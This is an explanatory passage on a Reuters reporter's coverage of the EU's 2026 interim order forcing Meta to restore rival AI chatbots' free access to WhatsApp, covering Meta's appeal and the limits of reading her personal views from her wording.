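That day Foo Yun Chee reported the company's reply in *Meta criticises EU antitrust move against WhatsApp block on AI rivals*. Meta argued that people could get AI assistants from app stores, websites, devices and operating systems, and that the Commission "incorrectly assumes" that WhatsApp is a key way to reach them. The story is a few paragraphs long and quotes only Meta. News agencies often publish a company's response separately from the charges, so a reader who saw only this story would have had a one-sided view of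 the dispute.

Meta then changed its terms twice, according to Hancock (2026), in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. In March it let the rivals back in for a fee. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to the old ban and added charges over it in April. In May Meta offered the rivals a month of free access.

On 9 June the EU ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October. Foo Yun Chee's report, *Meta ordered by EU to allow rival AI chatbots back on WhatsApp*, gave both sides this time. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for rivals to run a sustainable business, and that Meta seemed to expect to use WhatsApp's reach "to benefit its own AI assistant". Meta called the order regulatory overreach and objected that OpenAI and other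 very large companies would now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it.

To issue the order, the Commission had to show only that the matter was urgent and that Meta's conduct appeared "at first sight" to infringe competition rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order is not a finding that Meta broke the law. The Commission had last imposed interim measures in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026).

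Meta's argument depends largely on how important WhatsApp is to a company with a new assistant. It works best for OpenAI, which already reaches a vast audience through its own app. It is weaker for a start-up like Agentik, which has to persuade people to install something new, while Meta AI is already inside an app they open every day. In its full decision, the Commission rejected the argument, along with Meta's claims that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the decision.

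Speed is the other point of dispute. Ribera argued that competition in a fast-moving market can disappear long before a final decision. A fine in 2029, for example, would do little for a start-up that had closed in 2026. But the order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, so if the Commission turns out to be wrong about Meta, the company may have given its rivals a free service for up to three years.

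Meta told Foo Yun Chee in June that it would appeal, and it did so in August. Ferrari and Hirst (2026) first reported the appeal for MLex in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*. Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta, has confirmed that the case is before the General Court. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Meta has to keep access free during the appeal unless the court orders otherwise.

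Competition law has so far had a more immediate effect on AI companies than the AI Act. The Commission issued a binding order about six months after opening the WhatsApp investigation. By early December it had only asked questions under the AI Act, although it had held its powers under that law for just four months. The two laws also address different problems, since an order to open WhatsApp to more AI assistants does not make those assistants safer.

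### Her own views

None of these stories shows what Foo Yun Chee thinks about the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it. Reuters tells its reporters to keep their opinions out of the news, and editors review the wording before a story is published. Three people edited her report on the WhatsApp order.

Foo's wording is not good evidence of her personal opinion of the law. "Watered-down", in the May 2026 story, might suggest that she wanted a stricter law, while her July report that officials "touted" the same law and "talked up" its importance might suggest that she doubted its value, but these are all common newsroom phrases. Her choice of quotations is equally weak evidence, because it depends largely on who was speaking that day and who replied before the deadline. An interview, a panel discussion or a post in her own name would be much better evidence, but it is unclear whether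 she has ever given her views on AI in one.
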